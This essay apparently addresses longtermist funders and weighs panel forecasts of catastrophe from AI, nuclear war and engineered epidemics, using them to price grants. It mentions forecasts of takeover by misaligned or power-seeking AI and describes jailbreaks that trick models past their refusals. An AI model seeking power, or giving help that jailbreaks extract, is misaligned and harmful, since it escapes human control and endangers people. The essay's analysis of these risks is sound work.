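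The comparison suggests that funders would learn little about extinction risk from watching popular forecasts of AI progress, which isn't surprising, since questions can be popular for other reasons. The superforecasters mostly wanted to see actual harm, whereas the experts cared more about advanced capabilities and whether researchers had managed to align AI systems. The figures are rough because there were only eight raters, all of them fairly sceptical. They also depend on people predicting how they would react to future news, and Karger says he hasn't seen good data on whether people can do that. Those reactions may also be partly social, since both sides in the 22-person project said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds.

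### Other panels, other catastrophes

Other groups of forecasters have given estimates across almost the same range. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, had superforecasters review a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argued that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith first estimated the chance of this by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' median was about 1%. Samotsvety and the Good Judgment reviewers can't both be right, and a good forecasting record doesn't by itself lead to a low estimate.

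The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, provides more recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The panel forecast the risk under different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2050, the median expert forecasts were 1% and 5%.

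| Forecasters | What they forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2% |
| Longitudinal panel, median expert, 2026 | Nearly the same, with slow progress | 2% |
| Longitudinal panel, median expert, 2026 | Nearly the same, with rapid progress | 10% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
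| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | about 1% |

The first four rows can reasonably be compared. Even when assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower figure than the 2022 experts gave without any assumption about progress. Seeing four more years of AI is unlikely to have lowered the estimate by itself. More likely, the two panels contain different kinds of experts, which is another sign that recruitment affects the answer.

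The other rows measure different things. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild, but an AI takeover that kills nobody might be one if people permanently lost control of their future. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction, a world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, or a population below one million for just as long. Their definition leaves out a future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI rule they can never change, which many longtermists would count as a catastrophe. A funder who pooled the whole column would get a number that doesn't describe any particular event.

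### What the gap does to the value of a grant

The 20% and the 0.12% at least refer to the same event. Suppose, as before, that the alignment team's $10 million grant has a 10% chance of removing 5% of the baseline risk.

| Baseline risk | Risk removed by the grant | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (concerned group) | 10 basis points | $1 million |
| 0.12% (sceptical group) | 0.06 basis points | $167 million |
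| 10.06% (arithmetic mean of the two) | 5 basis points | $2 million |
| 1.7% (geometric mean of their odds) | 0.85 basis points | $12 million |

The grant is worth over 160 times as much to someone who believes the concerned group as to someone who believes the sceptics. If each group gets half the weight, the mean is 10.06%, and the concerned group supplies 10 of those 10.06 percentage points. If the sceptics had said zero, the mean would still be 10%. If they had said 1.2%, ten times their actual figure, it would be 10.6%. The eleven sceptics worked carefully for eight weeks, but they affect the mean almost entirely through the weight they were given, not through the estimate they reached.

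There is still a case for averaging. Because expected benefit rises in proportion to the risk, a funder who thinks each group equally likely to be right should act as if the risk were about 10%. Even an 18% weight on the concerned group raises the baseline to 3.7%, which is enough to bring the price down to NunoSempere's lower threshold of about $5.4 million per basis point. A funder would therefore have to be more than 82% confident in the sceptics to turn the grant down on price, which is a lot given how little anybody knows about forecasting extinction.

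But there is no good reason to weight the two groups equally. The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed so strongly, so the midpoint between the groups reflects how the project selected people. If they had chosen a concerned group that put the risk at 60%, the same rule would have given 30%. Averaging also gives the most influence to whoever names the highest number, so people who want grants for AI safety would have a reason to exaggerate the risk. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups, because both could be wrong in the same direction.

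The calculation also assumes that the grant removes the same share of the risk whichever group is right, which may well be false. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% because they expect society to respond to AI's dangers in time may think that other people would solve the alignment team's problem anyway, so the grant would remove less than 5% of an already small risk. Someone at 20% may think the problem is so hard that one team's method would remove only 1% of the risk if it worked. That alone would cut the 160-fold gap to about 33-fold, with the first forecaster's share still at 5%. A funder can avoid the assumption by asking each forecaster for both the risk and the share the grant would remove, then multiplying the two before averaging across forecasters.

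When a funder has to produce one number, averaging the two groups' forecasts is the better choice, but the funder should base the weights on a judgement of each group's reasons and record, and state them openly. One clue about their records comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Karger recommends running the calculation with each group's figure to see whether the decision changes, and for this grant it does.

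The baseline doesn't affect the ranking of the three applicants, as long as the share of risk each would remove doesn't depend on it. Even the choice between AI and nuclear war depends less on whether the funder trusts the experts or the superforecasters than the size of their disagreement suggests. In the 2022 tournament, both groups thought extinction from AI five or six times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. They agreed less about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause one.

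## Does the forecasting record show whom to trust?

The funder could choose a baseline risk more easily if either the experts or the superforecasters had proved more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on them. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

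Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group in the tournament scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the participants had some skill, but neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more skilled.

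But the two groups made different mistakes. In the table, the AI rows show the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the climate rows show median forecasts.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% | Happened |
| AI score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% | Happened |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | Happened |
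| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On average, the experts gave the four AI outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. But the experts did worse on climate technology, where they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. With only two fields, we can't tell whether the AI experts understood AI better or whether experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

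Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. It probably beat the no-change formula, though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. For parts of the value equation that have a past record, such as how often similar bills become law, the funder should still work out the trend before paying a panel, but extinction has no trend to extrapolate.

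### Accurate forecasters disagree about the long run

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly put extinction from AI near 0.4%, for example, the funder would have had some reason to prefer that figure.

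So neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. Short-run skill may still be useful over longer periods. The organisers compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, because nobody knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Skilled forecasters could be better than others at long-run questions and still disagree among themselves.

A real relationship could also have gone unnoticed. Luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions, many of them closely related, and this weakens any correlation:

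observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the beliefs).

Reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't noise. If it were 0.4 for the accuracy scores and 0.8 for the beliefs, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.17. That is below the 0.19 or so needed for significance with about 110 people, roughly the number who finished the tournament. These reliabilities are guesses, but they show that the result doesn't rule out a modest link. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

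A much older set of forecasts shows the same problem over decades. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders and the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last 25-year questions resolved in 2022.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other participants on proliferation questions, with average Brier scores of 0.034 against 0.057 (0 is perfect and 1 is worst). When these specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Expertise didn't help on borders, where specialists in the subject scored 0.097 and everyone else 0.092. Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy most for 25-year forecasts, where individuals were least accurate.

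This is evidence of skill over 25 years, and there is little else like it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most older long-range forecasts can't be compared with a simple baseline, so nobody knows how hard the questions were. But Tetlock's participants spent only about a minute on each country, and the questions were chosen to give them a fair chance. They also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the data can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

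The nuclear war forecasts are closest to the funder's problem. The table compares the average forecasts with what each group's 10-year forecast would imply if the risk stayed the same every year. For instance, a 5% risk per decade becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over a century.

| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Implied by their 10-year forecast | Others | Implied by their 10-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
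| 10 | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts gave much lower estimates than the non-experts for short periods, but the two groups had converged by 50 years, so knowing who was more accurate about proliferation doesn't help in choosing between their long-run forecasts. The non-experts' estimates rise more slowly over time than they would if the yearly risk were constant. The non-experts may have expected the world to become safer, but Tetlock and colleagues found that people in general raised their estimates too little as the period got longer. A funder can check for this by asking panel members for the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and asking anyone whose answers imply a steep fall in yearly risk to explain it.

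The experts also scored better on nuclear war itself, with a Brier score of 0.01 over the first 25 years compared with 0.06 for the others. That sixfold gap exaggerates the evidence in their favour. Twenty-five years without nuclear war had an 89% chance under an 11% forecast and an 82% chance under an 18% forecast, so the outcome is evidence for the lower forecast by a ratio of only about 1.09 to 1. If a nuclear weapon had been used, the experts would have scored worse than everyone else. Similarly, whoever gives the lowest forecast of existential risk will have the best score every year until a catastrophe happens.

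### Forecasts of AI progress have been too low

The errors about AI continued after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The coding forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

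| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on a hard coding test, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
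| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The 33% coding score is less dramatic than it looks, because it represents five problems out of 15, and a commenter noted that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

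Todd gives two reasons for the early errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also expected scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, but going from 2% to 4% tends to take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

These outcomes are limited evidence that the people who expected the fastest progress are the best forecasters. Most of the outcomes depend on how fast AI improves, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' probabilities for the four AI outcomes were 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four came from a single surprise about the speed of progress, the evidence is only between about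 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Todd also chose which forecasts to look at, and anyone who expects rapid change will look accurate in a period of rapid change.

According to Astral Codex Ten, some forecasting researchers treat the misses as one big correlated error and expect AI forecasts to improve. Others suspect that starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly, which works well in most fields, is the wrong method for AI. The misses have continued for four years, so a funder has good reason to give more weight to AI experts on the speed of progress and to check their forecasts against the recent trend.

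That doesn't mean accepting their estimates of the risk. The earlier panels showed that people disagree about the risk largely because they disagree about what advanced AI will do. A funder can use forecasts for different scenarios to account for faster progress without choosing a side. The 2026 panel's median expert forecasts of the risk were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, so moving 25 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise the overall estimate by two percentage points.

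Forecasters have been more accurate about AI's wider effects. Todd notes that most of them expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Forecasts of effects have been too high

In early forecasts of a randomised trial, people made the opposite mistake and expected AI to help much more than it did. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 people forecast the share of each group that would complete all three tasks before anyone knew the results.

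| Forecasters | Number | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (including 30 biosecurity experts) | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain. The difference between the virologists and everyone else had a p-value of 0.065 for the AI group, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the difference between the superforecasters and all the experts had a p-value of 0.239. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the ranking stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples.

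The trial's results are noisy too, because the percentages come from only five successes among 76 people and four among 77. With four successes out of 77, the true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' 16% was not far outside that range, but the overall median of 27% was well outside it.

Someone evaluating interventions mainly needs to know how much difference access to AI made. The superforecasters' median forecasts with and without AI differ by 8 percentage points, and the virologists' by 10. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to raise the rate by a third. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but the superforecasters' advantage seems to have come mainly from knowing how rarely novices succeed, and they were not clearly better at judging how much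 AI would help.

The people who forecast this trial most accurately didn't agree about risk either. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% overall and 0.18% among the 15 people with the best forecasts of the trial, but the middle half of those 15 people's answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and none were virologists.

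Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These forecasters changed their views more after a few months of new evidence than the AI sceptics had after eight weeks of argument, although their question was also more concrete and closer in time. They now expect 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat would show whether they have now made the same mistake as the people who forecast AI test scores.

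The trial lasted only eight weeks. The project in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* addressed a question closer to the funder's. David Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, including experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public. The forecasts covered short-run and long-run treatment effects in seven randomised trials, each with results from at least five years later.

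Experienced forecasters and academics were both more accurate than the public. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics on the main measure, partly because their stated confidence better matched how often they were right. But neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger randomly gave some participants advice on forecasting, details of the intervention or information about the place where the trial ran, but found no evidence that any of this improved accuracy. This suggests that sending panel members a long briefing may not improve their forecasts, though a description of an unfamiliar AI project may be more useful than extra details about a familiar kind of aid programme.

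These results make experienced forecasters a sensible choice for estimating an intervention's effect, but their advantage is small. Forecasters also don't need to be recognized "superforecasters" to be useful. DellaVigna and Pope asked experts and non-experts to predict the results of an experiment. They used measures such as effort, confidence and accuracy on earlier answers to pick out a group of non-experts who beat the experts on other predictions. A funder could choose forecasters in a similar way by asking candidates to predict the results of a few trials before they are made public.

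The laboratory trial is another reason to lower a panel's estimates of effects. No study gives a reliable correction for this kind of grant, so it is better to check whether the grant would still be worth making if the gain were half the estimate.

### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. ForecastBench is a leading test of this, which the Forecasting Research Institute updates with new questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models.

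ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices and conflict statistics, and takes "market" questions from forecasting and betting sites. The dataset questions suit a machine that can quickly look up base rates. Cassi's system was the first named system to score above the superforecasters on the market questions.

The statistics do not establish "parity." The p-value for Cassi's system overall was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. This result is consistent with either equal skill or a modest advantage for either side.

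Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, objected within weeks. Its article *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time. A second article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a forecaster who noted that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. A third, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, notes that the benchmark uses only yes-or-no questions.

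The company's other objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none demonstrably did better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So the market questions don't yet show that either adds anything to the price.

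Metaculus avoids most of these problems by recruiting ten professional forecasters each season and hiding their forecasts from the AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. In spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points that summer, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

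Adding weak forecasters to a panel can also make its pooled forecast much worse. In the summer results, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Humans came third and fourth, and another AI came fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, the winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, however. A few weeks earlier, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had compared such contests to exhibition matches, though de Neufville works with one of the AI forecasting companies. Still, together with the two seasons of near-ties against professionals, the win is strong evidence that the best AI systems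 are about as good as top human forecasters at predicting events a few months ahead.

### What AI forecasters have yet to show

The questions in these contests, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, typically resolve within months. To estimate a grant's value for a funder, the AI forecaster would instead have to estimate how much a policy that may never pass would change the chance of a catastrophe decades away.

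Astral Codex Ten reports that in about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what the condition meant. The institute's researchers think the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters, and they expect results from a new test in a few months.

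For causal forecasts, the institute is relying on its experiments with the strategy game Freeciv. Success there would show that an AI can distinguish causes from mere correlations in a world with fixed rules. It would be weaker evidence that the AI knows how a legislature will react to a disaster.

AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI, as humans do. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September. The institute's researchers said that telling the system to assume fast progress just produces higher numbers for every AI question, without the system working out what fast progress would mean for each one. A system that forecasts elections extremely well might therefore give a funder a poor answer about how a testing law would affect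 risk in a world with very advanced AI.

An AI's skill at forecasting over decades can be tested on past events without a long wait, but its training data may include the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that AI has matched superforecasters because they rest on questions whose answers were already known when the AI made its forecasts. A fairer test would use an AI trained only on data from before some past date, perhaps 1990, and ask it about the decades that followed. Such a test could include thousands of questions about wars, technologies and laws, far more than Tetlock's participants had time to answer, but it couldn't include an existential catastrophe.

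## How much do panels think policies would reduce catastrophic risk?

After choosing a baseline risk, a funder needs to know what share of it an intervention would remove. Several panels have estimated this share for policies on nuclear war, epidemics and AI. They forecast disasters that kill a stated number of people or do a stated amount of damage, so a longtermist has to convert their estimates before using them.

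### Six policies against nuclear war

In 2024, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. At least a month later, nearly all the participants took a second survey about the effects of policies.

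Everyone judged the same six policies. A crisis communications network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk to one another over encrypted lines built to survive attack. In a failsafe review, each nuclear-armed government would look for ways that a false alarm, technical fault or human error could lead to a launch, and plan how to prevent them. The table gives each group's median estimate of how much each policy would reduce the risk. It also gives the chance that each policy would be adopted, first without and then with $500 million for a nonprofit to pursue that policy.

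| Policy | Cut in risk (experts) | Cut in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15%, then 25% | 10%, then 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15%, then 30% | 7%, then 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20%, then 30% | 9%, then 12% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, then 10% | 5%, then 7% |
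| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10%, then 20% | 4%, then 5% |
| Treaty against making new bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5%, then 6.5% | 5%, then 9% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | | |

Halving the risk removes 2.5 percentage points from the experts' baseline of 5%, but only 0.5 points from the superforecasters' 1%. Williams and colleagues also calculated each participant's reduction in percentage points. The median was 2 points for experts and 0.3 for superforecasters, a slightly larger ratio.

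Experts and superforecasters agree more about the proportional effects of policies than about the baseline risk. Their baselines differ by a factor of five, while their estimates differ by a factor of 1.2 for the whole bundle and 1.7 for the communications network. The same pattern holds within each group. The middle half of the experts' baselines ranged from 1% to 18.5%, while the middle half of their estimates for the bundle ranged from a 31% cut to an 80% cut. This is partly because no policy can cut a risk by more than 100%. Agreement is weaker for the less popular policies. The experts' median for limits on AI was almost three times the superforecasters', and at least a quarter of the experts thought the test ban treaty would not reduce the risk at all.

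The baselines also look unreliable because two groups of superforecasters gave conflicting forecasts. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, a different group gave a 1% chance of a war that killed 10 million people by 2045, although such a war must be more likely than one that kills 800 million. The extra five years don't explain the difference, because the 2022 forecast is also higher per year. A funder can reasonably use this panel's estimate of the proportional reduction in risk and choose the baseline separately.

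Experts and superforecasters agreed most closely on priorities. When Williams and colleagues asked where the $500 million should go, both groups' average ranks put the six policies in the same order, with the communications network first and failsafe reviews second. The ranking can help someone choose between nuclear policies, but it can't show whether money would be better spent on nuclear policy than on AI policy.

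Participants expected some well-known proposals to do little to reduce risk. In the first survey, the median participant would not have changed their forecast of a catastrophe on learning that rival states would hold summits, or that the United States would promise never to use nuclear weapons first, even though the survey let participants count such events as signs of better relations.

### What the nuclear estimates assume

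If the six policies worked independently, each would remove its share of whatever risk the others had left. For the experts, the remaining risk would be

0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91 = 35%,

a cut of 65%. They said 50%, which makes sense if the policies overlap. The network and the reviews, for instance, could both stop a false alarm from leading to war. The superforecasters' figures multiply out to a 36% cut, slightly less than the 42% they gave for the bundle. They may think the policies reinforce one another, or the difference may just come from multiplying medians that belong to different people. Either way, someone who funds one of the six can't claim a sixth of the bundle's effect, because it depends on which of the others are already in place.

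The policies came with written descriptions and completion dates, so participants were judging much the same thing. But the descriptions assumed full adoption, with every nuclear-armed state, including North Korea, taking an active part in the network. Participants could still doubt how well it would work, and some pointed out that states have ignored existing hotlines. The panel didn't estimate the value of a network with only five or six members, which is a likelier result of a campaign. Leaving out such partial successes makes the campaign look less valuable than it is.

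Participants judged each policy's effect as if work on it began immediately, but its chance of adoption as if governments had three more years to decide. This mismatch biases the estimates in the other direction, because a policy that starts three years later has less time to prevent a war before 2045.

The panel probably also leaned towards people who believe in such policies. Williams and colleagues wrote to 514 experts and advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience and 110 finished the first survey. Few came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most worked in universities and think tanks. The researchers acknowledge that their list of policies favoured restraint over stronger arsenals, though some experts think stronger arsenals would deter war better. Experts with more years in the field expected the policies to do less. Since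 people tend to overestimate effects in randomised trials too, the experts' 25% for the network is better treated as a high estimate than a central one.

The survey's answers give a rough price for a grant. The median expert thought $500 million would multiply the network's chance of adoption by 1.4, which would take it from 15% to 21%. The median expert also thought the network would remove 0.85 percentage points of risk. So

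6% × 0.85 points = 0.051 points,

or about 5 basis points, at $98 million each. The superforecasters' medians were a multiplier of 1.3 and a reduction of 0.1 points, which give 0.3 basis points at about $1.7 billion each. The experts' baseline is five times as high, but their price is 17 times as low, because they were also more hopeful about the policy and about what money could do for it.

These basis points measure the risk of a war that kills 10 million people, which humanity would very probably survive. The 2022 tournament's forecasts give a rough idea of how likely a larger nuclear war would be to cause extinction. Its experts put the chance of a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) by 2100 at 8% and the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.5%, which implies that one in 16 such wars would end in extinction. Its superforecasters said 4% and 0.07%, which implies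 one in 57. A war that kills 10 million is less likely to end in extinction than one that kills 800 million, so the price per basis point of extinction risk would be at least $1.6 billion on the experts' figures and $95 billion on the superforecasters'. Both are at least hundreds of times NunoSempere's lower threshold of $5.4 million.

That isn't a good reason to give up on nuclear policy, because the extinction figures leave out the risk of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Williams and colleagues also advised against using their results this way. And the survey asked only about spending $500 million, when the first $5 million spent on a communications network might achieve far more per dollar than the other $495 million.

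### Safeguards against epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a similar exercise from 2025. A panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

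Participants then considered a separate scenario in which AI lets half of all non-experts make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk there at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with a package of three measures:

- a rule that the most advanced models stay closed, so that nobody outside the company can download and alter them;
- safeguards against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse;
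- laws in the major economies that make companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

The package removes 0.85 percentage points a year, or 68% of the risk in that scenario. Subtracting 0.4% from the 1.5% would be a mistake, because that figure belongs to a different scenario. Since the epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people, the measures would prevent at least

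0.85% × 100,000 = 850

expected deaths a year. The real figure could be much higher, because some epidemics would be far larger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6% would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. At that average, the package would prevent 17,000 expected deaths a year.

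The panel's forecast supplies only a small part of the calculation a longtermist needs. Suppose a $10 million grant would pay for a campaign for the whole package. The table gives one possible set of numbers for this case. Only the 0.85 points comes from the panel, and the rest are made up for illustration.

| What the funder needs to know | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI reaches the ability in the scenario | 20% |
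| Reduction in annual risk if the package is in force | 0.85 points |
| Extra chance of adoption because of the grant | 1 point |
| Years for which the package makes a difference | 10 |
| Chance that such an epidemic becomes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these together gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.0017 basis points, at a cost of about $5.9 billion per basis point. The cost would fall to about $6 million per basis point if the grant raised the chance of adoption by 10 points and one epidemic in ten led to an existential catastrophe. The same grant would save 17 expected lives at the minimum death toll (about $590,000 per life), or 340 at an average of 2 million deaths (about $29,000 per life). The estimate for a funder who cares about people alive today is therefore also very sensitive to numbers the panel didn't supply.

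The calculation leaves out the package's benefit if AI never reaches that ability. The risk would then be about 0.3% a year, so including this benefit could multiply the total by at most 2.4. A more serious problem is that even if the package cuts the risk of an epidemic by 68%, it may cut the risk of extinction by less. Order screening may stop an amateur with a grudge, but anyone capable of making a pathogen that threatened everybody would probably also know how to get around the screening.

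The package would also be hard to adopt. Two of its parts apply to AI companies, and the rule about closed models would have to bind developers in every country that can build an advanced model. Companies have already released capable open models, and no law can recall the copies. A campaign for DNA screening alone could be much easier to win, but the 0.85-point estimate is for the whole package.

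It is also unclear how close the world is to the scenario. OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, which most of the panel had not expected until after 2030. So the condition behind the 1.5% forecast has arguably been met. But a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza still looked a long way off after the laboratory trial, in which AI didn't help novices complete the tasks.

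### Asking about the steps instead

In three workshops held by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, 36 experts and forecasters considered crises that began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of each further step: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear strike on a US state. They could also add paths that skipped steps. The organisers then calculated how much a 1% cut in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of a nuclear strike on a US state.

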